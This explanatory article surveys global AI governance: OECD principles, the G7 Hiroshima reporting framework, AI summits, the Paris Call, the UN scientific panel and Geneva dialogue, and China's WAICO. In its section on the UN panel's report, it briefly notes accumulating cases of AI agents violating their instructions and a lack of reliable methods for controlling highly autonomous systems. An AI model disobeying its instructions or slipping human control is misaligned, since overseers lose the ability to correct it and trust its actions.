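# Global AI governance in international relations and multilateral institutions

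## What the term means and how scholars describe the field

Global AI governance means the rules, forums and organisations through which states and others try to steer artificial intelligence beyond any one country's borders. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The G7 group of large democracies issued a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted an AI treaty in 2024. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body, was established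 in Shanghai the same month.

None of these bodies has authority over the rest, and people who want international rules for AI disagree about what to set up next. Some want like-minded states to write the rules among themselves, while others want forums where every state has a seat. Many of those who worry most about advanced AI want an agency with the power to inspect. All of them use vocabulary from international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another.

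### The basic vocabulary

"Global governance" means rule-making and coordination beyond the nation state, without a world government. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to regional as well as worldwide rules, and to companies and civil-society groups as well as governments. *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Furendal and Lundgren, 2026) also includes informal networks and practices. Both definitions cover EU regulations and technical standards written by engineers' associations.

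*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that many kinds of actor take part, but states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how to carry it out. This finding, based on public documents and first-hand observation of UN and other debates up to mid-2025, contradicts the assumption, encouraged by such a broad concept, that companies and campaign groups now matter as much as governments. In 2024, for instance, the UN General Assembly adopted one AI resolution that the United States had proposed and another that China had proposed, both without a vote. Natorski could not establish what part, if any, outside groups had played in either resolution.

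Those resolutions and the OECD AI Principles are soft law, meaning norms that governments or companies agree to without a legal duty to comply. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is hard law because it creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. The distinction matters less in practice than in formal terms, since soft law can become influential once governments start to cite it and copy it into statutes.

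Institutions also differ in who may join. A like-minded group, such as the G7, limits membership to states that share certain values or capabilities. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced the 2023 code of conduct. A universal forum, such as the General Assembly, admits any state. Legal force varies independently of membership. For example, UNESCO's recommendation has the support of nearly every state but is not legally binding.

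### Two uses of the same words

In AI safety, "governance" has another sense. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a field that "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". Its central problem is "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that will make the development and use of such systems beneficial. Dafoe motivates the problem with a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in strategic domains such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. In the scenario, nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. For Dafoe, the AI governance problem is to prepare for this moment and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

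Dafoe's research agenda treats AI governance as a task that may have a deadline. Dafoe says the agenda focuses on extreme risks because its intended readers prioritize extreme stakes, and it does not assume that such outcomes are probable. Much of the work it calls for lies outside international relations. Dafoe compares the field to planning a new city, where some people study the price and strength of steel (for AI, the technical possibilities), others study the quarrels between developers and residents (the politics), and others work on the master plan ("ideal governance").

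In international relations, by contrast, "global AI governance" refers to existing institutions and the study of them. A declaration counts as part of it once governments adopt it, whether or not it does any good. In Dafoe's sense, the same declaration matters only if it improves the odds of a safe transition. The world can therefore have a great deal of AI governance by the international relations definition and hardly any by Dafoe's.

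The overlap is still large. Dafoe's own statement of the problem includes the word "global", and the agenda's pages on how to avoid an AI race are ordinary international relations. They describe options ranging from informal norms through soft-law agreements and treaties to permanent institutions like the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can rule on disputed cases and check compliance. Dafoe also lists six conditions that make cooperation between states more likely, and in 2018 judged AI worse than other fields on four of them: agreement on what counts as compliance, ease of verifying it, low risk from another party's cheating, and weak incentives to cheat. Dafoe thought AI might do better on the other two, a shared perception of danger and a tolerable relationship between the parties. The last of these depended on relations between China and the West, which Dafoe then considered fairly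 cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

Dafoe's later slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), define governance in two ways. The descriptive definition covers any processes that produce and carry out decisions, while the normative one covers only good processes, meaning those that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Tallberg and colleagues similarly divide their research programme into empirical work that maps and explains institutions and normative work that judges them. The two traditions differ largely in the standards they apply. Dafoe's agenda judges institutions above all by how well they prevent catastrophe, whereas Tallberg and colleagues judge them by democracy and justice. The traditions also borrow from each other. The book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, for example, uses a term from international relations when it traces the "global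 AI regime complex" to argue how institutions can cope with increasingly powerful systems.

### Why govern AI above the national level at all

Tallberg and colleagues give two reasons to govern AI globally. The first is that AI causes harms that cross borders. For example, autonomous weapons could shift the balance of power even for states that never built any. Countries with looser rules may also gain a competitive edge, which gives every country a motive to loosen its own, so common minimum standards would leave them all better off. The second reason is that multinational firms develop the technology. A company that designs chips in one country, trains models in another and sells them in fifty can evade any single regulator.

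Both reasons explain why governments might want common rules. To explain whether governments get them, Tallberg and colleagues point to three older types of explanation: powerful states shape institutions to suit themselves, states with shared interests build institutions to overcome mistrust and poor information, and norms spread because advocates push them. They add that cooperation is harder in military affairs, where one side's gain tends to be the other's loss, than in civilian uses, from which everyone might benefit. The leading example of the first reason is a weapon, so common rules may be harder to reach in that case.

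For a time, international organisations seemed to be overtaking governments in AI governance. Using a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues counted 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021 and 154 by national authorities, with international organisations taking the lead in 2020. The count is now dated, and the comparison always depended on what counts as an initiative. Tallberg and colleagues include the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, among their examples of initiatives by international organisations, though many people would classify it as domestic law for a bloc of 27 countries. They also cite an OECD database that held more than 700 national AI policy initiatives in 2021.

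### The regime complex

Scholars most often call this collection of institutions a "regime complex", a term that comes from a study of plant genetic resources. International-relations scholars had long used "regime" for the rules on one subject, typically with a core treaty and an organisation to run it. The standard example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) showed that the rules on ownership of plant genes did not fit this model.

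For most of history anyone could take a seed or a cutting, because the genetic material in it belonged to nobody. Biotechnology then made genes valuable. Seed and drug companies wanted property rights over what they bred or extracted, and developing countries rich in wild species wanted ownership of the raw material and a share of the profits. No single negotiation resolved these claims. Raustiala and Victor found the relevant rules in five places: a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders, two agreements under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop-research centres with large gene banks, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. They called this a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". The important word is "nonhierarchical",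 because no agreed principle determined which rules prevailed when two of the five sets conflicted.

From this structure they drew four expectations:

- Existing rules constrain new ones, since negotiators never start from a blank page.
- Governments shop for the forum most favourable to them.
- Rules contradict one another where two regimes meet, because different ministries negotiate them on different timetables. Diplomats respond with "savings clauses", which mark off one agreement from another.
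- Negotiators often settle for wording vague enough to cover the conflict. States then work out what it means in practice and later rewrite the formal rules to match whatever worked.

AI fits the definition well. Trade has the WTO at its centre, but Tallberg and colleagues (2023) found no equivalent for AI and a growing number of institutions working in parallel. Some AI rules also grew out of older ones, consistent with the first expectation. In 2015, for example, an amendment added provisions on automated driving to the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecast that the world would probably get this untidy arrangement rather than a single institution. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) thought the complex already existed but was weak, and argued that strengthening it was the most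 realistic course.

The third expectation, which concerns contradictions between legal duties, fits AI less well. Binding agreements made up much of the plant-gene complex, but most AI instruments impose no legal duties. Two sets of voluntary principles can differ for years without forcing any government to choose between them, so governments face less pressure to reconcile them than they did with the plant-gene agreements.

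Tallberg and colleagues propose five dimensions for sorting what the complex contains: whether an instrument covers AI broadly or one application, whether authority is centralised, whether the law is hard or soft, whether its makers are public or private, and whether it deals with military uses. Centralisation describes the field more than any one document, but the other four sort instruments quite clearly. The OECD AI Principles are broad, soft, public and civilian. The Council of Europe's convention is also broad, public and civilian, but it is legally binding. The long-running talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms-control treaty, concern one military application and could produce a binding protocol. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues judged the whole field decentralised, mostly public and inclined towards soft law. Two European instruments,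 the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, have since added hard law, but the instruments with the widest membership remain soft.

### Mapping the complex

*The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, is the first attempt to count and code the whole complex. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), which builds on it, the study coded more than a hundred institutions, and its main findings were that the field has no hierarchy, its institutions cluster in Europe, and they hardly differ in function. Geith's related conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, shows the approach. It breaks a regime complex down into scale, diversity, density and hierarchy (roughly, how many institutions there are, how much they differ,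 how much they overlap and whether any outranks the rest) and tracks these with a new dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) extends the comparison to other policy issues. It still describes the AI landscape as nascent and partly overlapping, and doesn't report consolidation around a centre.

The earlier study *Mapping global AI governance* (Schmitt, 2022) seems to disagree. It describes a fragmented field that nonetheless centered on the OECD because of its expertise and its power to set norms. The two findings are compatible if one distinguishes influence from authority, since other bodies can copy the OECD's wording even if the OECD has no right to overrule them.

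The weak division of labour is easy to see, since the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 have all issued general principles for much the same technology. The European tilt is more open to question, because it may partly reflect researchers' focus on formal institutions and published texts, both of which Europe produces in large numbers. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports that regional forums representing 62% of the world economy have built their own practical, flexible arrangements, which accounts of a race between Washington, Beijing and Brussels leave out.

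Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to add what the larger map lacks, namely what each institution values. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and bodies so as to represent Western, UN, regional and China-led efforts, and scored the emphasis each puts on a set of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. They then computed an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

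The EU AI Act scores −2, the UN's panel and dialogue score 0, and a 2025 statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies scores +2. None of the eight Western and like-minded entries makes closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, but six of the other seven do. Guey and colleagues also report that bodies which screen members for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to all give more weight to sovereignty and development.

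That last pattern is somewhat suspect. "Openness" is one of the terms in the index, so a body that admits everyone and praises openness in its founding text scores closer to the positive end partly because of how the index is built. The team also assigned the scores itself, without formally testing whether independent coders would agree. The contrast over development is more reliable because it rests on a separate score.

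Every map of this kind is based on texts, members and mandates, and similar wording can hide disagreement between the people who wrote it. In a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidelines, Anna Jobin and two co-authors found that the same few principles recurred, but that the guidelines differed widely on what those principles meant and how to apply them. A count of institutions also gives a summit declaration the same weight as the EU AI Act, and it leaves out national laws that bind foreign companies, which may matter more to a developer than any declaration.

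The most serious gap is in measuring whether governance changes behaviour. Guey and colleagues come closest, with a score from 0 to 5 that gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. This measures whether a body is equipped to act, but not whether anyone behaves differently as a result. Tallberg and colleagues cite research on "ethics washing", in which companies sign voluntary guidelines while avoiding regulation. If a developer endorses a code that asks it to test models for dangerous abilities, but it already ran those tests, the code has changed nothing, however prominent it is. To find an effect, a researcher would need to compare what the company did before and after signing, and what similar companies did that never signed.

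## The case for rules agreed among like-minded states

One argument for agreeing rules among like-minded states is that the United States and its allies are home to most of the leading AI developers, so an agreement among them can reach most of the relevant companies without waiting for more than 190 governments. States that already share a view of human rights and markets also have less to argue about. Once they agree on a text, other states have reasons to copy it, because many ministries lack the expertise to draft rules and companies that sell worldwide may already have adapted to the first set. Raustiala and Victor found, in studying the rules on plant genes, that existing rules constrain later negotiators, which favours the states that write rules first.

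It is fairly easy to test whether small groups of states agree quickly and whether outsiders follow them, but harder to find out whether the rules change what developers do.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments, took about a year to develop. In May 2018, an OECD committee decided to form an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the text in May 2019.

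The first half sets out five principles for everyone with a stake in AI, and above all for those who deploy or operate it:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, build up shared resources such as data and computing power, adapt regulations so trustworthy systems can move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. As soft law, an OECD recommendation carries only "an expectation that Adherents will do their best". Many of the duties also come with qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context", which leave companies to judge how much to do.

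The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, and revised the rest of its Recommendation on AI in May 2024. Under the most concrete addition, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The revision also added passages on misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and environmental sustainability.

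Formal membership of the OECD's AI principles has grown slowly, from 42 countries in 2019 (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*) to 46 governments by July 2021 (White & Case, *AI Watch*). When Saudi Arabia joined, the number of non-OECD states was ten, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. With the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48 states.

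In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in Osaka and welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so this is the best evidence that countries outside a like-minded group will follow its lead. However, it only shows that they will accept very general language. The United States and China could both accept a principle of accountability without agreeing on who should be accountable to whom.

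The OECD's definition of an AI system went from soft law into hard law. The 2023 version describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as a forecast, a text or a decision. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, both completed in 2024, use nearly the same terms, and the definition helps determine which products the AI Act covers. But 22 of the EU's 27 members also belong to the OECD, so these governments were mostly reusing their own words. The OECD also adapted its wording to work done elsewhere, changing "real" environments to "physical" ones partly to align with other international processes.

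Groups of like-minded states become less like-minded as they expand. The OECD has brought in more countries through the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada first proposed in 2018 as an international panel of experts. According to the OECD, the two organisations formed a combined partnership in July 2024. It had 44 member countries, including Brazil, India, Senegal and Singapore, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has now endorsed a text that calls for respect for democratic values.

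### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By late October they had a non-binding code of conduct (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the process's two main parts: guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and the code, which gives developers more detailed guidance. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and working on technical standards. A "Friends Group" of 57 countries and one region supports the process.

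Setting up monitoring took longer than drafting the code. G7 ministers committed to monitoring in March 2024. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire and, according to the UK Government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, tested a draft with 20 organisations that summer. It opened the reporting framework in February 2025, about fifteen months after the code appeared.

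In the original version, a company answers 39 questions in seven sections: finding risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, publishing information about models, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Specific questions include how the company tests whether a model is fit to leave development and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. The form sets no page limit, and each company decides whether to describe one model or the whole firm. The first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

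Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little information the reporting form can produce. Of its 39 answers, 36 refer the reader to the Transparency Hub on the company's website, and most of those answers contain nothing else. The answer on testing before release is one sentence naming a section of the Hub. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, Anthropic wrote "yes". A few answers are more informative. For example, all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and Anthropic has signed an agreement to share threat information with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

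The linked pages may be thorough, but Anthropic can change them at any time, and readers have to gather the answers from them before comparing Anthropic with another developer. Bogen and colleagues found the same practice among other large developers. Companies with the most to disclose and the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail in the form than small firms did.

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's September 2025 analysis, covers the first 20 organisations to report. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its findings. Larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger additional safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond piloting technical tools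 such as watermarks.

These findings describe what companies wrote about themselves. The OECD warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and conducted interviews. They judged most of the companies' answers too general to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not distinguish practices already in place from those they planned.

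Participation has grown, with the OECD publishing 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to 30 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Cohere reported for the first time in 2026. Google took part in the first round, according to the OECD (2025). Meta and xAI are not among the organisations that reported. More than 50 organisations pledged to use a new version of the form, which the OECD (2026) launched in May. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had published a report using it, but Amazon and Mistral, which had both pledged, had not.

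Much of the growth came from organisations far from frontier AI development. Those reporting in 2026 include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. This is partly by design, since the new version has a simpler format for small firms and separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. Chinese developers are ineligible because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or that adheres to the OECD principles, and China meets none of these conditions. The framework therefore excludes some of the companies whose conduct most concerns its G7 sponsors.

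### The summits, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

The AI summits included a wider range of countries from the start. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where both the United States and China signed a declaration. Natorski quotes its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose models. Meetings followed in Seoul and San Francisco in 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. De Roucy-Rochegonde notes that the Paris organisers, who expected participants from more than 100 countries, shifted the emphasis from safety to "action". Supporters of small groups can cite this as a case of a meeting losing focus as it grew. But France, a G7 member, made the change, so size was not the only cause.

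The Seoul summit produced the most specific promise of the series, the Frontier Safety Commitments, in which developers agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks for handling severe risks. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect, although the EU was also preparing similar legal duties.

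The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has no such deadline. It was agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron, seven weeks after leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed that earlier appeal. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The call remained open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. It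 also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results.

Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the ability to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods and faster warnings of serious incidents.

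*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no common limit on acceptable risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. Its toughest phrase, "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", refers to standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the promise adds little in a country that has none.

The missing signatories are a bigger problem for the like-minded view, which assumes that the group holds most of the AI capability. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Three of the leading American companies signed even though their government did not. The Paris Call therefore covers part of the frontier only through companies' own promises, without any commitment from the one state with direct authority over those companies.

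Britain hopes to do better during its 2027 presidency of the G20. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
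- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The compact would follow the route of 2019, when a small group took its text to the G20 summit in Osaka for endorsement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the support of both the United States and China. Winning that support will be harder than it was in Osaka, because independent checks on developers demand far more of a government than general principles do.

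### Do the rules change anything?

Defenders of voluntary rules accept that these rules are weak and value them as preparation for stronger ones. The OECD argues that voluntary reporting can reduce regulatory fragmentation, and Bogen and colleagues think it can help organisations converge on shared terms and evaluations. A parliament that later wants mandatory reports could start from questions companies have already answered. This is plausible because legislators used wording from the OECD's definition that diplomats had already negotiated.

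A questionnaire is harder to reuse than a definition, however, if the answers do not match. Thirteen of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one focused on a single model. Participants also objected strongly to any ranking of their reports. Their objection is understandable, because a ranking could penalise honesty, but ruling one out removes one of the few pressures a voluntary system can apply. Binding law may already explain some of the companies' practices. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies' Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

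Seeking international agreement can also delay domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain intends to seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could end up with neither common safeguards nor its own legislation.

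There is little evidence on how these rules affect conduct. A 2024 OECD review concluded that the principles were a significant and useful reference for national policymaking, but the OECD was assessing its own work, and the review concerned policy more than developers' behaviour. For the Hiroshima code, several companies told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues describe similar internal benefits, but these are all participants' own accounts. Neither study compared companies before and after they took part, or with similar companies that stayed out, so neither can show that the code made any model safer. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state how the framework has changed their governance and which measures they have put in place.

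At least 15 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have reported in both years, so a partial test is now possible. Researchers could check whether their descriptions became more specific or listed new safeguards. They would still need outside evidence that the safeguards exist, and the OECD's revision of the questions in 2026 will make the two sets of answers harder to compare.

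## The case for a forum open to every state

Most governments had no part in writing the OECD principles or the G7's code of conduct. Supporters of a universal forum object to this because they think governments whose citizens are affected by AI should have a say in the rules, and because they doubt that rules covering only some countries can contain a technology that crosses borders. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, makes this case most fully.

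UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023 for twelve months. According to the UN, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They received more than 250 written submissions, and over 500 experts joined their 18 thematic sessions. The final text represents a majority consensus, so not every member endorsed every point.

### The count of 118 countries

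The Advisory Body's best-known finding is that 118 countries took part in none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, while 68 took part in some and seven in all. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group.

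The choice of initiatives partly determined this result. The seven countries that took part in every initiative are the members of the G7, and no other country could have done so because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers. The OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership also share many members, so each adds few new countries to the count.

The Advisory Body acknowledges in a footnote that its sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which every state could join. Including UNESCO's recommendation would have cut the number of countries party to nothing from 118 to nearly zero. The figure therefore shows that most states were absent not from AI governance altogether but from the small-group initiatives, including the Bletchley and Seoul summits, where governments discussed the most capable models.

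People often quote the figure in a stronger form. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), for example, describes the 118 countries as having joined no influential international process on AI. That is true only if UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's resolutions have no influence. But the count treats countries that endorsed a finished declaration the same as those that drafted it, so probably even fewer governments shaped the wording than the count suggests.

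### Three gaps and seven recommendations

The Advisory Body identified gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. The representation gap is that most countries were absent from the initiatives in its sample. The coordination gap is that separate initiatives could develop into incompatible sets of rules. The Advisory Body saw the same problem inside the UN, where many agencies deal with some aspect of AI but none deals with the whole. In technical standards, for example, the main international bodies went from 3 AI standards in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency.

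The implementation gap is the difference between commitments and results. Compliance is often voluntary, and many countries lack the money, skills and computing power to act on what they have endorsed.

A forum open to every state directly addresses only the gap in representation. It can improve coordination if the existing bodies agree to use it. Implementation depends mostly on money and national governments, as the Advisory Body acknowledged.

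Its seven recommendations were deliberately modest. They called for a network with light support from the UN, and the Advisory Body left the idea of an international AI agency for later. Governments have taken up some of the recommendations much more fully than others:

| Recommendation | Purpose | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Yearly assessments by independent experts | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
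| Policy dialogue | Talks twice a year among governments, companies and civil society | The same resolution created it; the first two sessions are ten months apart |
| AI standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards | The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and two other standards bodies opened an online database in July 2025 |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, data and computing power | The Global Digital Compact called for partnerships with similar aims, but did not create the network |
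| Global fund for AI | Money and equipment for countries that lack them | Still a proposal in July 2026, according to Fudan University |
| Global AI data framework | Common rules on training data | The Compact asked a UN commission to form a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support for the other six | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which opened in January 2025, does part of this work |

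In September 2024, the month the Advisory Body reported, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly set the terms for both in resolution A/RES/79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. These two proposals cost little and oblige no government to change its laws, which may explain why they advanced fastest. The fund would do most for countries without their own computing power, but it needs donors.

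### The Scientific Panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Panel is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments and leaves the policy choices to them. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

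Much of the preliminary report concerns unequal access. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in poorer countries lags far behind. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports the Panel's finding that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Companies from these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Panel also found that current models and tests cover only a tiny fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. This affects safety as well as convenience, since a health ministry may rely on a system that nobody has tested in its patients' language.

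The Panel reported that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents, which act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. It also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It added that governments need evidence before they act, but that clear evidence may arrive too late. The Panel, which has members from every region, including two from China, has therefore stated a concern that critics sometimes attribute to a few Western laboratories.

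The Panel, which had only a few months to work, listed the effects of AI on jobs, the risk of biological misuse and the effectiveness of governance tools among the subjects where evidence is thin. It found dozens of governance instruments in use but little measurement of whether they work, the same weakness that Bogen and colleagues found in companies' Hiroshima reports. Military AI is outside its mandate. The Panel is meant to speak to the whole world but still depends on money from rich countries. Its donors include Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation.

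Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the UN (2026), the programme covered the opportunities AI offers, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights.

The Dialogue session produced little. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that Guterres named four priorities (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency) and that participants stressed cooperation based on science. Its report mentions no negotiated text or new commitment by any government. The resolution set up the Dialogue for discussion, so the session did not fail by that standard, but it left the implementation gap unchanged. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

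The UN process was also slow. Almost three years passed between the Advisory Body's first work and the first Dialogue, while the G7 produced its code of conduct in about five months. But the UN was setting up permanent bodies, whereas the G7 was drafting a text.

### China's version: any sovereign state, development first

China also argues for universal membership, but through an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, along with an action plan whose principles include respect for sovereignty, development, safety and open cooperation. Any sovereign state could join without passing a test of political values. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), justifies the project by citing the severe under-representation of developing countries and the fragmentation of AI governance. The Advisory Body made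 both complaints in 2024. A new organisation gives developing countries another seat but also adds to the fragmentation.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in attendance. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the regional communications body RCC, includes wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's objectives. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the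 founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam then signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November China counted 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify. Its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

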